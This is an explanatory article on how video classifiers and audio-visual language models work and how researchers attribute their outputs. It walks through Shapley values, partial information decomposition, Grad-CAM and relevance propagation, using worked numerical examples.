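# Explaining video classifiers and audio-visual captioning models

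## How video and audio-visual networks work, and what it means to explain them

A video classifier is a neural network that takes a short clip and outputs a label, usually the name of the action shown, such as juggling or opening a door. An audio-visual captioning model takes a clip's images and soundtrack and writes a sentence about both. Engineers train both kinds of network on large numbers of examples instead of programming them with rules. Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs are mostly right. The trained network often works well, but nobody can tell by reading the weights why it gave one output and not another. Research on explaining these networks tries to find out what in the clip an output depended on, and how that information got from the input to the output.

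*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a street scene to illustrate a fault in current models. The video shows a blue car and a woman walking a dog, but the only sound is an ambulance siren from outside the frame. When the prompt asks for a description of sights and sounds, the model often invents an engine noise and a bark and leaves out the siren. The caption is fluent, but it doesn't show whether the network failed to pick up the siren or picked it up and wrote about the car anyway. An engineer would fix those two faults in different places.

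### The input and the early designs

A video network receives a clip as a block of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel in each frame. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, a classifier whose usual input is eight frames of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 1.2 million numbers. It used one frame in every 32, so most of the original video never reached the network. A clip contains static information, such as colour, texture and scene, which a single frame can show, and dynamic information, such as motion and order, which exists only across several frames.

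A sound recording is a long series of pressure readings. Most networks work from a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other, in which brightness shows loudness. A siren appears as a bright line that rises and falls. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives typical settings. Qwen2.5-Omni is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that appears throughout this research. Its software takes 16,000 readings a second and measures loudness in 128 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, then moves the window forward by 10 milliseconds and measures again. One second of sound becomes an image 128 values high and about 100 wide.

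Image classifiers came first, and the successful ones used convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and records how well the pixels under it match the filter's pattern. Filters in early layers respond to lines and corners, and later layers combine those responses to detect more complicated shapes. Such a network can be run on every frame of a video and its outputs averaged, but averaging discards the order of the frames, so this method cannot tell opening a door from closing it, as Carreira and Zisserman pointed out in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (2017).

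One remedy was to compute the motion in advance and give it to the network as input. An earlier network that took stacks of raw frames had done about as well as one that took single frames, which suggested that it had learned little about motion. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, therefore trained two networks. The spatial stream received a single still frame. The temporal stream received a stack of ten optical flow fields, each recording how far every pixel moves, horizontally and vertically, from one frame to the next. Each stream produced its own class scores, which the system then combined. The two-stream design is easier to explain because appearance and motion stay apart until the last step, though the separation is imperfect because a flow field also shows the outline of whatever is moving.

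The other remedy was to let the filters extend through time. In 3D convolution, a filter covers a small patch of the picture over several consecutive frames. Carreira and Zisserman inflated the filters of an image network called Inception, copying each N by N filter N times along the time axis and dividing the weights by N. A video that repeats one still image then gets the same response as the image did in the original network. Their network, I3D, therefore begins its training on video as an image classifier stretched over time, and experiments are needed to find out how much motion it ends up using. On Kinetics, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips of 400 human actions, I3D scored 71.1% from the frames, 63.4% from optical flow and 74.2% with the two sets of predictions averaged. Adding flow helped even though the 3D filters could in principle have learned all the motion they needed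 from the frames.

### Transformers: tokens, attention and logits

Later video networks are mostly transformers, a design that came from language processing. A transformer handles its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and typically small squares cut from frames in video. TimeSformer cuts each frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 tokens per frame and 1,568 for eight frames. The network turns each square into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), adds a code for its place and time, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

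Each layer updates every token's vector in two steps. An attention step adds information from other tokens, then a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately and adds its output. If h is the vector entering the layer, a is the attention output and f is the feed-forward output, the next layer receives h + a + f. Because layers add to the vector instead of overwriting it, researchers can ask how much each layer contributed.

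An attention layer computes three vectors from each token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get scores, turns these into weights that sum to one, and gives the token the weighted sum of the values. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where softmax turns the scores into weights and d is the length of the key vectors. A token with a heavy weight adds almost nothing to the sum if its value vector is close to zero, which is one reason for caution about pictures of attention weights.

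Bertasius and colleagues trained two versions of TimeSformer, each with 85.9 million parameters. In the first, each token could attend only to tokens in its own frame, while in the second it could attend to tokens in every frame. On Kinetics, the first scored 76.9% and the second 77.4%. On Something-Something-V2, where the labels name what a hand does to an object, the first scored 36.6% and the second 58.5%. A classifier can evidently do well on Kinetics without modelling time, so a high score there is poor evidence that it uses motion.

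A classifier outputs one score for each label. A language model outputs one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 150,000 entries in Qwen2.5-Omni. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again for the next one. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Each word of a caption can therefore depend on the clip, the prompt and the caption so far. For example, "barking" may be predicted as much from an already written "a dog is" as from anything in the recording.

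### Audio-visual language models

An audio-visual language model is a language model that also takes video and audio as input. A vision encoder turns frames into vectors, an audio encoder does the same for slices of the spectrogram, and trained modules called adapters convert both into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the visual, audio and word vectors as one sequence.

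In Qwen2.5-Omni, a picture token covers 28 by 28 pixels and a sound token about 40 milliseconds. The Qwen Team interleaves them in two-second chunks, with the picture tokens first in each chunk, and gives every token a time index so that the model can match pictures to sound. Because each token can attend only to earlier ones, sound tokens can draw on the pictures in their own chunk, but picture tokens can draw on sound only from earlier chunks. Anyone tracing how pictures and sound mix inside the model has to account for this.

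The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that drops the fixed chunks and aligns sound and picture by absolute time. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), each sound token covers 160 milliseconds, timestamps are written as ordinary text among the tokens, and the model has grown to hundreds of billions of parameters. Researchers who study the internals mostly work on far smaller models. Selvakumar and colleagues, for example, ran their main experiments on a Qwen2.5-Omni with 3 billion parameters. Researchers would need to test whether a finding at that size holds for a model perhaps a hundred times larger.

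### What an explanation claims

People use the word "explanation" for claims about a network's input, what it represents, or its mechanism. In the street scene, a claim about the input might be that the word "engine" depended on the part of the picture that shows the car. Researchers express this kind of claim as an attribution, which is a score for each part of the clip, often drawn over the frames as a heatmap. A claim about what the network represents might be that the vectors at the sound tokens contain the information that a siren is sounding. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier they train on the vectors to see whether it can recover that information. A claim about mechanism goes further and identifies the internal step that carried information from the car's tokens to the word "engine". To support it, researchers have to interfere with that step and show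 that the output changes.

Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support another. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of work on network internals, that a heatmap can show what an output is sensitive to without showing how the network computes it, and that a probe can detect information the network never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines the second problem in vision transformers trained to count objects. In one experiment, the researchers gave the network an image with one object and copied in the internal state for a second object from another run. The count changed from one to two, but only when they copied the state into the early layers.

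If a probe detects the siren in the sound tokens, the encoder has captured it and the fault lies later in the model. The probe result does not show that the siren had any influence on the caption.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Earlier work had often conflated the two, but an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, if a caption mentions an engine and the heatmap highlights the car, the heatmap is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network relied on those patches.

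They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also warn against measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help users. Their example is an invented system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that came with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with what the model computed. The danger is greatest when someone acts on the explanation. A judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than with no explanation.

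Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. The first is that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently has failed. The second is that when a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, the explanations should be similar too. The third, which heatmaps need, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. If so, a researcher can test a heatmap by erasing the parts with the highest scores and checking that the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg report this last assumption without endorsing it, and it clearly fits video poorly. No single frame shows that a door is opening; the evidence is in how the frames differ, so it is unclear how much of it to assign to any one frame.

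They did not expect any method to pass such tests everywhere, and called for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The problem remains. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so conclusions vary with the task and the model.

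### From still images to video

Explanation methods for video began as extensions of methods for images. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve published between 2015 and 2024, and the oldest applies a heatmap technique for single images to a 3D network. There are few mathematical obstacles to this, because a method that divides an output score among the pixels of one image can also divide it among the pixels of sixteen frames.

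Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks*, objected that the resulting explanations are often "ill-adapted" to video. Their main complaint was that such a heatmap mixes space and time, so the viewer cannot tell whether a region is bright because of how it looks or how it moves. They also observed that designers of new networks tended to add a few visualisations as an afterthought, to back up a good benchmark score. Among heatmap methods that use a network's internals, they knew of only two made specifically for video, one of them their own. They proposed a framework for methods that are designed for video from the start and light enough to run in near real time, for instance on surveillance footage. Under this framework, developers should also consider who will read the explanation, since a user with no background in machine learning may get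 nothing from one that is faithful but confusing.

Doctors use ultrasound after chest surgery to check for lung sliding, the movement of the lung's surface against the chest wall during breathing. Unlike a tumour, sliding cannot be seen in a single frame. A doctor relying on a classifier to detect it needs to know whether the classifier responded to the movement or to something else, such as the edge of the image. *Explainability of deep learning models in medical video analysis*, a survey of work up to 2022, found that eight of eleven studies processed their videos frame by frame. Most used explanation methods developed for images, often Grad-CAM or a similar heatmap. Only three of the eleven evaluated their explanations. Two used human judgement, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue measures plausibility, and one used computed measures.

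Methods made for video have multiplied since 2019, and the complaint has become more specific. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a highlighted region does not show whether the model relied on the person's motion, the object's motion, or the interaction between them. Explanations built from a single person's pose avoid that ambiguity but leave out every other source of motion.

Work on the internals of these networks is even more recent. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) examines a 12-layer video transformer and says that researchers have rarely extended such experiments from text and images to video. Selvakumar and colleagues describe their April 2026 study as the first of its kind on audio-visual language models. By November, *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) had analyzed single tokens. It starts from the logit of one piece of a caption word, such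 as the "iren" of "siren", and traces signed contributions back to the video, the sound, the prompt and the text already written.

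## Why time and a second modality make attribution harder: the theory

An attribution divides one output among the parts of an input. This is already difficult for a photograph, because several parts may hold the same evidence and there are too many combinations of parts to test. Video makes both problems worse, and the order of its frames can also decide the label, which is barely a problem with photographs. A soundtrack adds a further difficulty because the answer may depend on how the sound relates to the picture. Small invented examples are enough to show where the usual methods go wrong.

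### Order

A film of a hand picking up a cup, played backwards, shows a hand putting a cup down. The two clips contain the same frames in reverse order. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) use this pair of actions in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* to explain why frames need to be processed in the right order.

Suppose a classifier's score for "picking up" is 1 on the forward clip and 0 on the reversed one, and an attribution method scores each frame only by what that frame shows. Both clips contain the same frames, so their frame scores have the same total. That total can't account for both outputs, because it would have to be 1 for the forward clip and 0 for the reversed one. Scoring smaller regions within each frame doesn't solve the problem. Arrangement matters in photographs too, since a face with its features shuffled is no longer a face. But few classifiers are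 ever given shuffled faces, while the reversed clip is an ordinary clip with its own correct label.

A better method lets a frame's score depend on which other frames are present. Suppose the clip has only two frames, A with the cup on the table and B with the cup in the air. The classifier outputs 1 for A followed by B and 0 for anything else, including either frame alone. We can build the clip by adding the frames one by one, each in its proper position. If A is added first, the output stays at 0 until B raises it to 1, so B gets the credit. If B is added first, A gets the credit. Averaging over both orders of adding them gives each frame a score of ½. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players. For the reversed clip, both frames score 0, so the scores now add up to the classifier's output for both clips.

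The values still don't show that order mattered. A classifier that needs both frames, in either order, would also get ½ and ½ on the forward clip. Telling the two classifiers apart requires swapping the frames.

*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of existing attribution methods for sequences in general, which vary the item at each position but don't reorder the items. In its toy game, a player draws items one after another, and a hat is worth 3 points if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise. The example sequence is three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves, which are worthless without a left one. It scores 0, and so does every subset that keeps the items in order. Ordinary Shapley values are therefore 0 for every item, although moving the bag to the front would make the hats worth 9 points in total.

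Their own method both removes items and moves them to other positions. It computes one number for the average effect of an item's presence and another for how that effect changes as the item moves later. They tested it on hospital records, text and synthetic data. Video would be harder, because 16 frames have about 21 trillion possible orders and hardly any of them look like real footage.

### Redundant frames

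Suppose a classifier can recognize juggling from any single frame of a 16-frame clip, so it outputs 1 if it receives at least one frame and 0 if it receives none. The simplest way to measure a frame's importance is leave-one-out, which removes the frame and measures how far the output falls. Removing any one frame leaves fifteen others, so the output stays at 1. Every frame therefore scores 0, even though the classifier needs at least one of them.

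Shapley values handle this case better. Whichever frame goes in first raises the output to 1, and the other fifteen add nothing. Each frame goes first in one-sixteenth of the possible sequences of adding, so each gets 1/16, and the total is 1 as it should be. In general, if there are n parts and v(S) is the output when the network receives only the parts in set S, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

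where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change that part i makes when it joins S. The first is the fraction of all sequences of adding in which exactly the parts in S come before it.

Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, applied the Shapley value to video, treating whole frames as the parts and keeping the frames in every subset in their original order. They justify this choice with three requirements, and only the Shapley value meets all three. The values must add up to the network's output minus its output for an empty clip. Two frames that always make the same difference must get the same value. A frame that always adds at least as much to one label as to another must get at least as high a value for the first label.

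The drawback of this kind of fairness is that Shapley values are the same whether any one frame is enough or every frame is needed. Suppose the classifier needs all 16 frames of a different clip and outputs 0 if any are missing. Only the last frame added changes the output, and each frame comes last in one-sixteenth of the sequences, so each again gets 1/16. Leave-one-out separates the two cases, giving every frame 0 in the juggling clip and 1 in this one, but it was useless for explaining the juggling clip by itself, so neither measure is sufficient alone.

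A photograph can also hold redundant evidence, since one wheel may be enough to identify a bicycle. In video, redundancy is the norm because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Price and Damen examined TRN, a 2020-era classifier that compares small sets of frames, on the hand actions of Something-Something-V2. The more frames the network already had, the less another one contributed on average. In a typical eight-frame clip, about four frames lowered the score of the correct label.

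### The number of parts

The formula requires the output for every subset of the parts. A heatmap that divides an image into a 7 by 7 grid has 49 regions and 2⁴⁹ subsets, or about 560 trillion. The same grid over 16 frames has 784 regions and 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets, a number with 237 digits. Exact calculation is infeasible in both cases, but a sample of subsets large enough to cover an image reasonably well would cover almost none of the subsets for a clip.

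Treating whole frames as the parts makes the task manageable. Price and Damen put exact calculation for a 49-frame video at 10¹⁴ evaluations, and reduced this to 49,000 by sampling subsets at each length. On 16-frame clips, where they could also compute the exact values, sampling fewer than 19% of the subsets gave estimates that correlated with those values at 0.99. Each of their evaluations re-ran only a small module on top of stored frame features, whereas an audio-visual language model has to process the remaining sequence again for each subset. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* allows inputs of up to 30,000 tokens. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) use only 2,000 sampled subsets in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, a study of speech recognisers that also use lip movements. Each of these runs also needs a replacement for the missing parts, and the resulting input may be unlike any the network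 trained on.

Grouping parts together saves computation, but it can change how the credit is divided. Suppose the juggling clip has a soundtrack, and any one of its 16 frames, or the sound, is enough by itself. If the frames and the sound count as 17 separate parts, each has a Shapley value of 1/17, so the picture gets 94% of the credit and the sound 6%. If all the frames count as a single part, the picture and the sound get half each, even though the network and the clip haven't changed.

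Cappellazzo and colleagues add up the sizes of the values for the sound features and for the picture features, then compare the two totals. They follow *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022), a method for models of images and text. Where the evidence is redundant, the modality that is cut into more pieces can get the larger total for that reason alone. This matters for any study that reports how much a model relies on each modality.

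### Two modalities

If the whole picture track is one part and the whole soundtrack is the other, four runs are enough: with both, with each alone and with neither. Suppose the scores are 0 for neither, 0.8 for the picture, 0.6 for the sound and 0.9 for both. When the picture goes in first it adds 0.8 and the sound then adds 0.1. When the sound goes in first it adds 0.6 and the picture then adds 0.3. The Shapley values are the averages:

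picture: (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55

sound: (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35

They add up to 0.9, the full score. But in a removal test on the full clip, taking away the picture lowers the score by 0.3 and taking away the sound lowers it by 0.1, which leaves more than half of the score attributed to neither. Somebody who ran only the removal test might conclude that the network barely uses the sound, although the sound alone produces two-thirds of the full score.

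Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, measure the overlap with what they call a cooperation score:

v(both) − v(picture) − v(sound) + v(neither)

Here the score is 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.5. A negative score means the two modalities together achieve less than the sum of what each achieves alone.

One possible reason is compensation, which means that the network makes more use of one input after losing the other. Unlike redundancy, which is a property of the evidence itself, compensation is a change in how the network behaves. We cannot tell from the four scores whether it happened, because a network that always added 0.8 for the picture and 0.6 for the sound, but capped its output at 0.9, would produce the same scores without changing how it used either input.

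Detecting compensation therefore requires a measurement inside the network. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* reports one for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. For caption words that name the source of a sound, such as "baby", replacing the sound with silence lowered the contribution from the sound tokens by 0.66 logits on average and raised the contribution from the picture tokens by 0.69, and the word's logit hardly changed. A test that only removed the sound and measured the word's logit would have suggested that the sound was irrelevant to these words.

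Another example is the question "Does the sound match the picture?" On a scale where guessing scores 0, a model scores 0 with the picture alone, 0 with the sound alone, and 1 with both. The table compares this case with the first example and two other simple cases.

| Case | Picture alone | Sound alone | Both | Shapley values (picture, sound) | Loss on removal (picture, sound) | Cooperation score |
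|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.55, 0.35 | 0.3, 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Does the sound match? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | +1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | −1 |

The last three cases share only their Shapley values. A model reported to be "half audio" could be comparing the two modalities, adding them up, or able to work from either one alone. Patches of a photograph also interact, but adding sound makes it possible for an answer to lie only in the relation between what is visible and what is audible.

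Some of this depends on the choice of score. Hu and colleagues use accuracy over a whole dataset. Parcalabescu and Frank object that accuracy misses cases where a model used a modality but still answered incorrectly, so they use the model's predictions instead.

The cooperation score also depends on the scale of the output. If one input doubles a risk and the other triples it, the risks are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the score is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. On a logarithmic scale the same effects add up and the score is 0. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), which analyses networks that predict survival from tumour images and gene activity, uses log-risk for this reason. Interaction scores computed from logits and from probabilities can differ in the same way.

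Networks can learn to combine modalities when the task requires it. In 2022, Hu and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on several tasks. When the task was to judge the mood of tweets with pictures, a network that received only the text did as well as those that received both. The networks did learn to combine modalities when they had to determine whether one sentence follows from another, with each sentence treated as a modality.

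### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The cooperation score falls with redundancy and rises with synergy, so a dataset with equal amounts of both can score 0, the same as one whose modalities never interact. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition, which is designed to measure redundancy and synergy separately.

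The decomposition starts from mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit of information if both answers were equally likely. The decomposition splits the information that picture and sound give about an answer into four terms. Two are unique information, one for each modality, which is available only from that modality. In the street scene, the colour of the car is unique to the picture and the siren is unique to the sound. The third is redundant information, which is available from either modality, as when a dog can be both seen and heard barking. The fourth is synergistic information, which is available only from the two modalities together.

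Whether the sound matches the picture is a pure case of synergy. Suppose the picture is equally likely to show a dog or a cat, and the sound, chosen independently, is equally likely to be a bark or a meow. Knowing only the picture or only the sound leaves the chance of a match at 50%, while knowing both determines the answer. Each modality alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the answer, and the pair gives 1 bit.

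With P for picture, S for sound and Y for the answer, the terms have to satisfy

I(Y; P) = redundant + unique to P

I(Y; S) = redundant + unique to S

I(Y; P and S) = redundant + unique to P + unique to S + synergistic

*Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023) also states that the information the picture adds once the sound is known equals the picture's unique information plus the synergistic information. This explains why simple tests disagree, since giving a network one modality alone measures unique plus redundant information, while removing that modality from the full clip measures something closer to unique plus synergistic information.

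There are three equations and four unknowns. Mutual information fixes the left-hand sides, but we have to define one of the terms on the right, usually redundancy, before we can solve for the others. Researchers have disagreed about that definition since 2010.

The dispute began with a simple case in which the picture shows a dog or a cat, the sound is independently rain or wind, and the correct caption names both. There are four equally likely captions, so the total information is 2 bits, and most people would say that 1 bit is unique to the picture and 1 bit to the sound. Williams and Beer defined redundancy by measuring how much each source reveals about each possible answer, taking the smaller amount, and averaging over the answers. The picture and the sound each rule out half of the captions, so each provides 1 bit about every caption, and the redundancy is 1 bit. It follows from the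 equations that neither source has any unique information and that the remaining bit is synergy.

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected that this compares amounts of information and ignores what the information is about. They proposed that when the answer is just a copy of the two sources, redundancy must equal the information the sources hold about each other, which here is zero. Some researchers dispute this requirement. If we rename the captions A, B, C and D, the letters don't show that half of each caption came from the picture, and a statistical measure arguably shouldn't depend on names.

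Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus among them. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can keep all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: no amount is negative, renaming the outcomes changes nothing, and the information about a two-part answer equals the information about the first part plus the information about the second part given the first. Better mathematics therefore won't remove the need to choose between approaches.

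Machine-learning studies often use a definition that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. As *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) explains, to calculate synergy it considers every arrangement that keeps each modality's relation to the answer as it is in the data but lets the relation between the modalities change. Synergy is the information the two modalities together give in the real data, minus the least they give in any of these arrangements. In the matching question the minimum is 0, so the synergy is 1 bit. In the rain-and-wind example, the definition gives the intuitive result of 1 bit unique to each source.

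This decomposition works only for two sources. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, showed that extending it to more sources makes some terms negative. The number of terms also grows from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 166 with four, so a decomposition over 16 frames is infeasible.

In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid a third source by holding the question's text fixed and decomposing only what picture and sound contribute to the model's answer. They used questions about music videos, including a set designed to require both modalities. On that set, about 59% of the information for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni was unique to the picture, 27% was unique to the sound and 13% was synergistic. Synergy was about 10%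 for both the 3-billion-parameter version and VITA-1.5, another 7-billion-parameter model. Redundancy was close to zero throughout.

Fang and colleagues conclude that these models combine little information across modalities. They may well be right, but the questions could account for part of the shortfall. With the sound removed, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the same set fell only from 62% to 58%, so it could answer or guess most of what it got right without listening. The method also averages all the tokens of a modality into one vector before estimating the four terms. This discards most of the information about when each thing happened, including much of the evidence for whether a sound and a movement coincide.

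## Heatmaps computed from a single run of a video classifier

Estimating Shapley values takes many runs of the network. Faster methods run the classifier once, on the unaltered clip, and build a heatmap from numbers inside the network. Some use activations, which are the values a layer outputs, or attention weights. Others also use gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to an internal value is how fast the score changes as that value increases slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all its values, so an explanation can take well under a second.

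### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed the best-known of these methods, *Grad-CAM*, for images. It uses the last convolutional layer of a network, which outputs a stack of small maps called channels. Each channel records where in the picture one learned pattern occurs. Earlier layers respond to simpler patterns, and the fully connected layers that often follow discard location, so the last convolutional layer is a compromise between detecting complex patterns and preserving their location.

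To explain the label "playing tennis", the method takes that label's raw score, y, and computes its gradient with respect to every cell of every channel. It then averages the gradients within each channel to get one weight per channel. If Aᵏ is channel k and Z is the number of cells in it, the weight is

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all cells (i, j). Finally, it multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together and sets negative totals to zero:

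heatmap = ReLU( Σ αₖ Aᵏ )

Suppose one channel responds to rackets and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to snow and has a weight of −0.2. A cell where the racket channel is 4 and the snow channel is 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where the racket channel is 0 and the snow channel is 5 gets −1, which is set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted only evidence for the chosen label, and found that keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects.

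For the image networks used, the map is a 14 by 14 grid that software enlarges to the size of the photograph, so it is blurry. Its weights are approximate because the method treats everything after the last convolutional layer as if it were linear.

### What a 3D network does to the map

The same arithmetic works on a 3D convolutional network, whose channels have a time axis as well as height and width. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) describes an early application to C3D, a small 3D network that takes 16 frames. The maps come from C3D's last convolutional layer and are enlarged to the resolution of the video.

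Enlarging the map hides how little information about time it holds. *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (Hiley, Preece and colleagues, 2020) examined a C3D classifier whose last-layer maps measured 2 by 7 by 7, so each location had only two values for the whole clip, one for every eight frames. Any movement that appears between frames in the enlarged heatmap comes from interpolating between those two values. C3D's frames are consecutive, so eight of them last about a quarter of a second. In a classifier that samples one frame a second, each value in the same grid would cover eight seconds.

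The usual 3D version of Grad-CAM also averages the gradients over time, which can erase evidence about order. For example, a classifier might have a channel that responds to open doors. Activity in this channel late in the clip raises the score for "opening a door", and activity early in the clip lowers it by the same amount. The gradients are +1 in the second half and −1 in the first, so they average to zero and Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight. The feature that distinguishes opening from closing therefore disappears from the heatmap.

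*Saliency Tubes* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the first heatmap methods designed for 3D networks. Instead of gradients, the method uses the weights that the classifier's final layer assigns to each channel for the chosen label. It drops channels with weights below a threshold, computes a weighted sum of the rest, and resizes the result to match the clip's length and frame size. When the heatmap is displayed as a stack of frames, the bright region forms a tube through time.

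Stergiou and colleagues demonstrated the method on MFNet, a 16-frame 3D network. In a tai chi clip, the map was bright during a backward step and a movement of the left hand, but not during the forward step in between. In a clip labelled "open door", it was bright on the moving hand and later on the moving door. After the door left the picture, the map stayed bright where the door had been. They took this as a sign that the network responds to the area of the motion and not just to the object. The remaining brightness could also come from stretching a coarse map over time.

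They also compared MFNet with a network that applies 2D convolutions to separate frames. On a clip of someone stirring, the 2D network's map was active in every frame, but MFNet's was active mainly during the stirring. The comparison uses a few pictures from two networks that also differ in other ways, so it is weak evidence for the paper's claim that 3D convolutions learn motion better.

The same group soon also reported that similar actions share most of their last-layer activations, so their maps highlight the same region. In *Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation*, Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019) therefore traced the channels that matter for a label back through the earlier layers and displayed those as well.

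### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns a relevance value to each pixel. It passes the output score backwards through the network, and each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that fed it. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel values add up to the score. In one common version, deep Taylor decomposition, a neuron in a hidden layer divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If its relevance is 6 and its three inputs contributed 2, 1 and −3, they get 4, 2 and 0.

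Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, computed such heatmaps for a C3D network trained on about a million sports videos. In a tumbling clip, the heatmaps highlighted the athlete's hands, especially when they touched the trampoline, and ignored the trees behind. The researchers also added up the relevance in each frame over 1,000 test videos and found that the first and last frames received more than the middle ones. An untrained copy of the network showed the opposite pattern, so the architecture alone did not cause this border effect.

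They suspected that 16 consecutive frames were too short and that training had led the network to rely on the edges of the clip for hints of what lay beyond it. They tested this by spacing the frames further apart without retraining. The border effect shrank, and taking every second frame raised accuracy about 1% above the baseline of 60%, counting a prediction as correct if the true label was among the top five. This is a good use of heatmaps because the pattern led to a hypothesis the researchers could test by changing the input.

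Their experiment also shows that a frame can be bright in a heatmap without containing anything special. At the smallest spacing, the input was a single frame repeated 16 times, and the border effect was still strong. Since all 16 frames had the same content, the extra relevance at the ends could only reflect their position.

### Attempts to separate motion from appearance

Relevance maps, too, mix appearance with motion. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, tried to separate the two by subtraction. They first computed a relevance map for the whole clip. Then they took each frame, repeated it to make a frozen clip of the same length, and computed a second map for the same label. A frozen clip contains no motion, so they treated its map as the frame's spatial relevance and subtracted it from the original:

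motion relevance = relevance in the real clip − relevance in the frozen clip

If a pixel on a moving arm scores 0.8 in the real clip and 0.3 in the frozen one, the method attributes the difference, 0.5, to motion. The frozen clip repeats a single frame instead of filling the rest of the clip with black, because a sudden change to black would itself look like motion.

In a clip of a man doing pull-ups, a C3D classifier's original map marked most of the scene as relevant, especially edges. After the subtraction, positive values remained mainly on the man's head and body, and were strongest at the top and bottom of the exercise. The background, the metal frame and the video's watermark were negative. In a clip of a tennis serve, positive values remained on the ball and the player's upper body.

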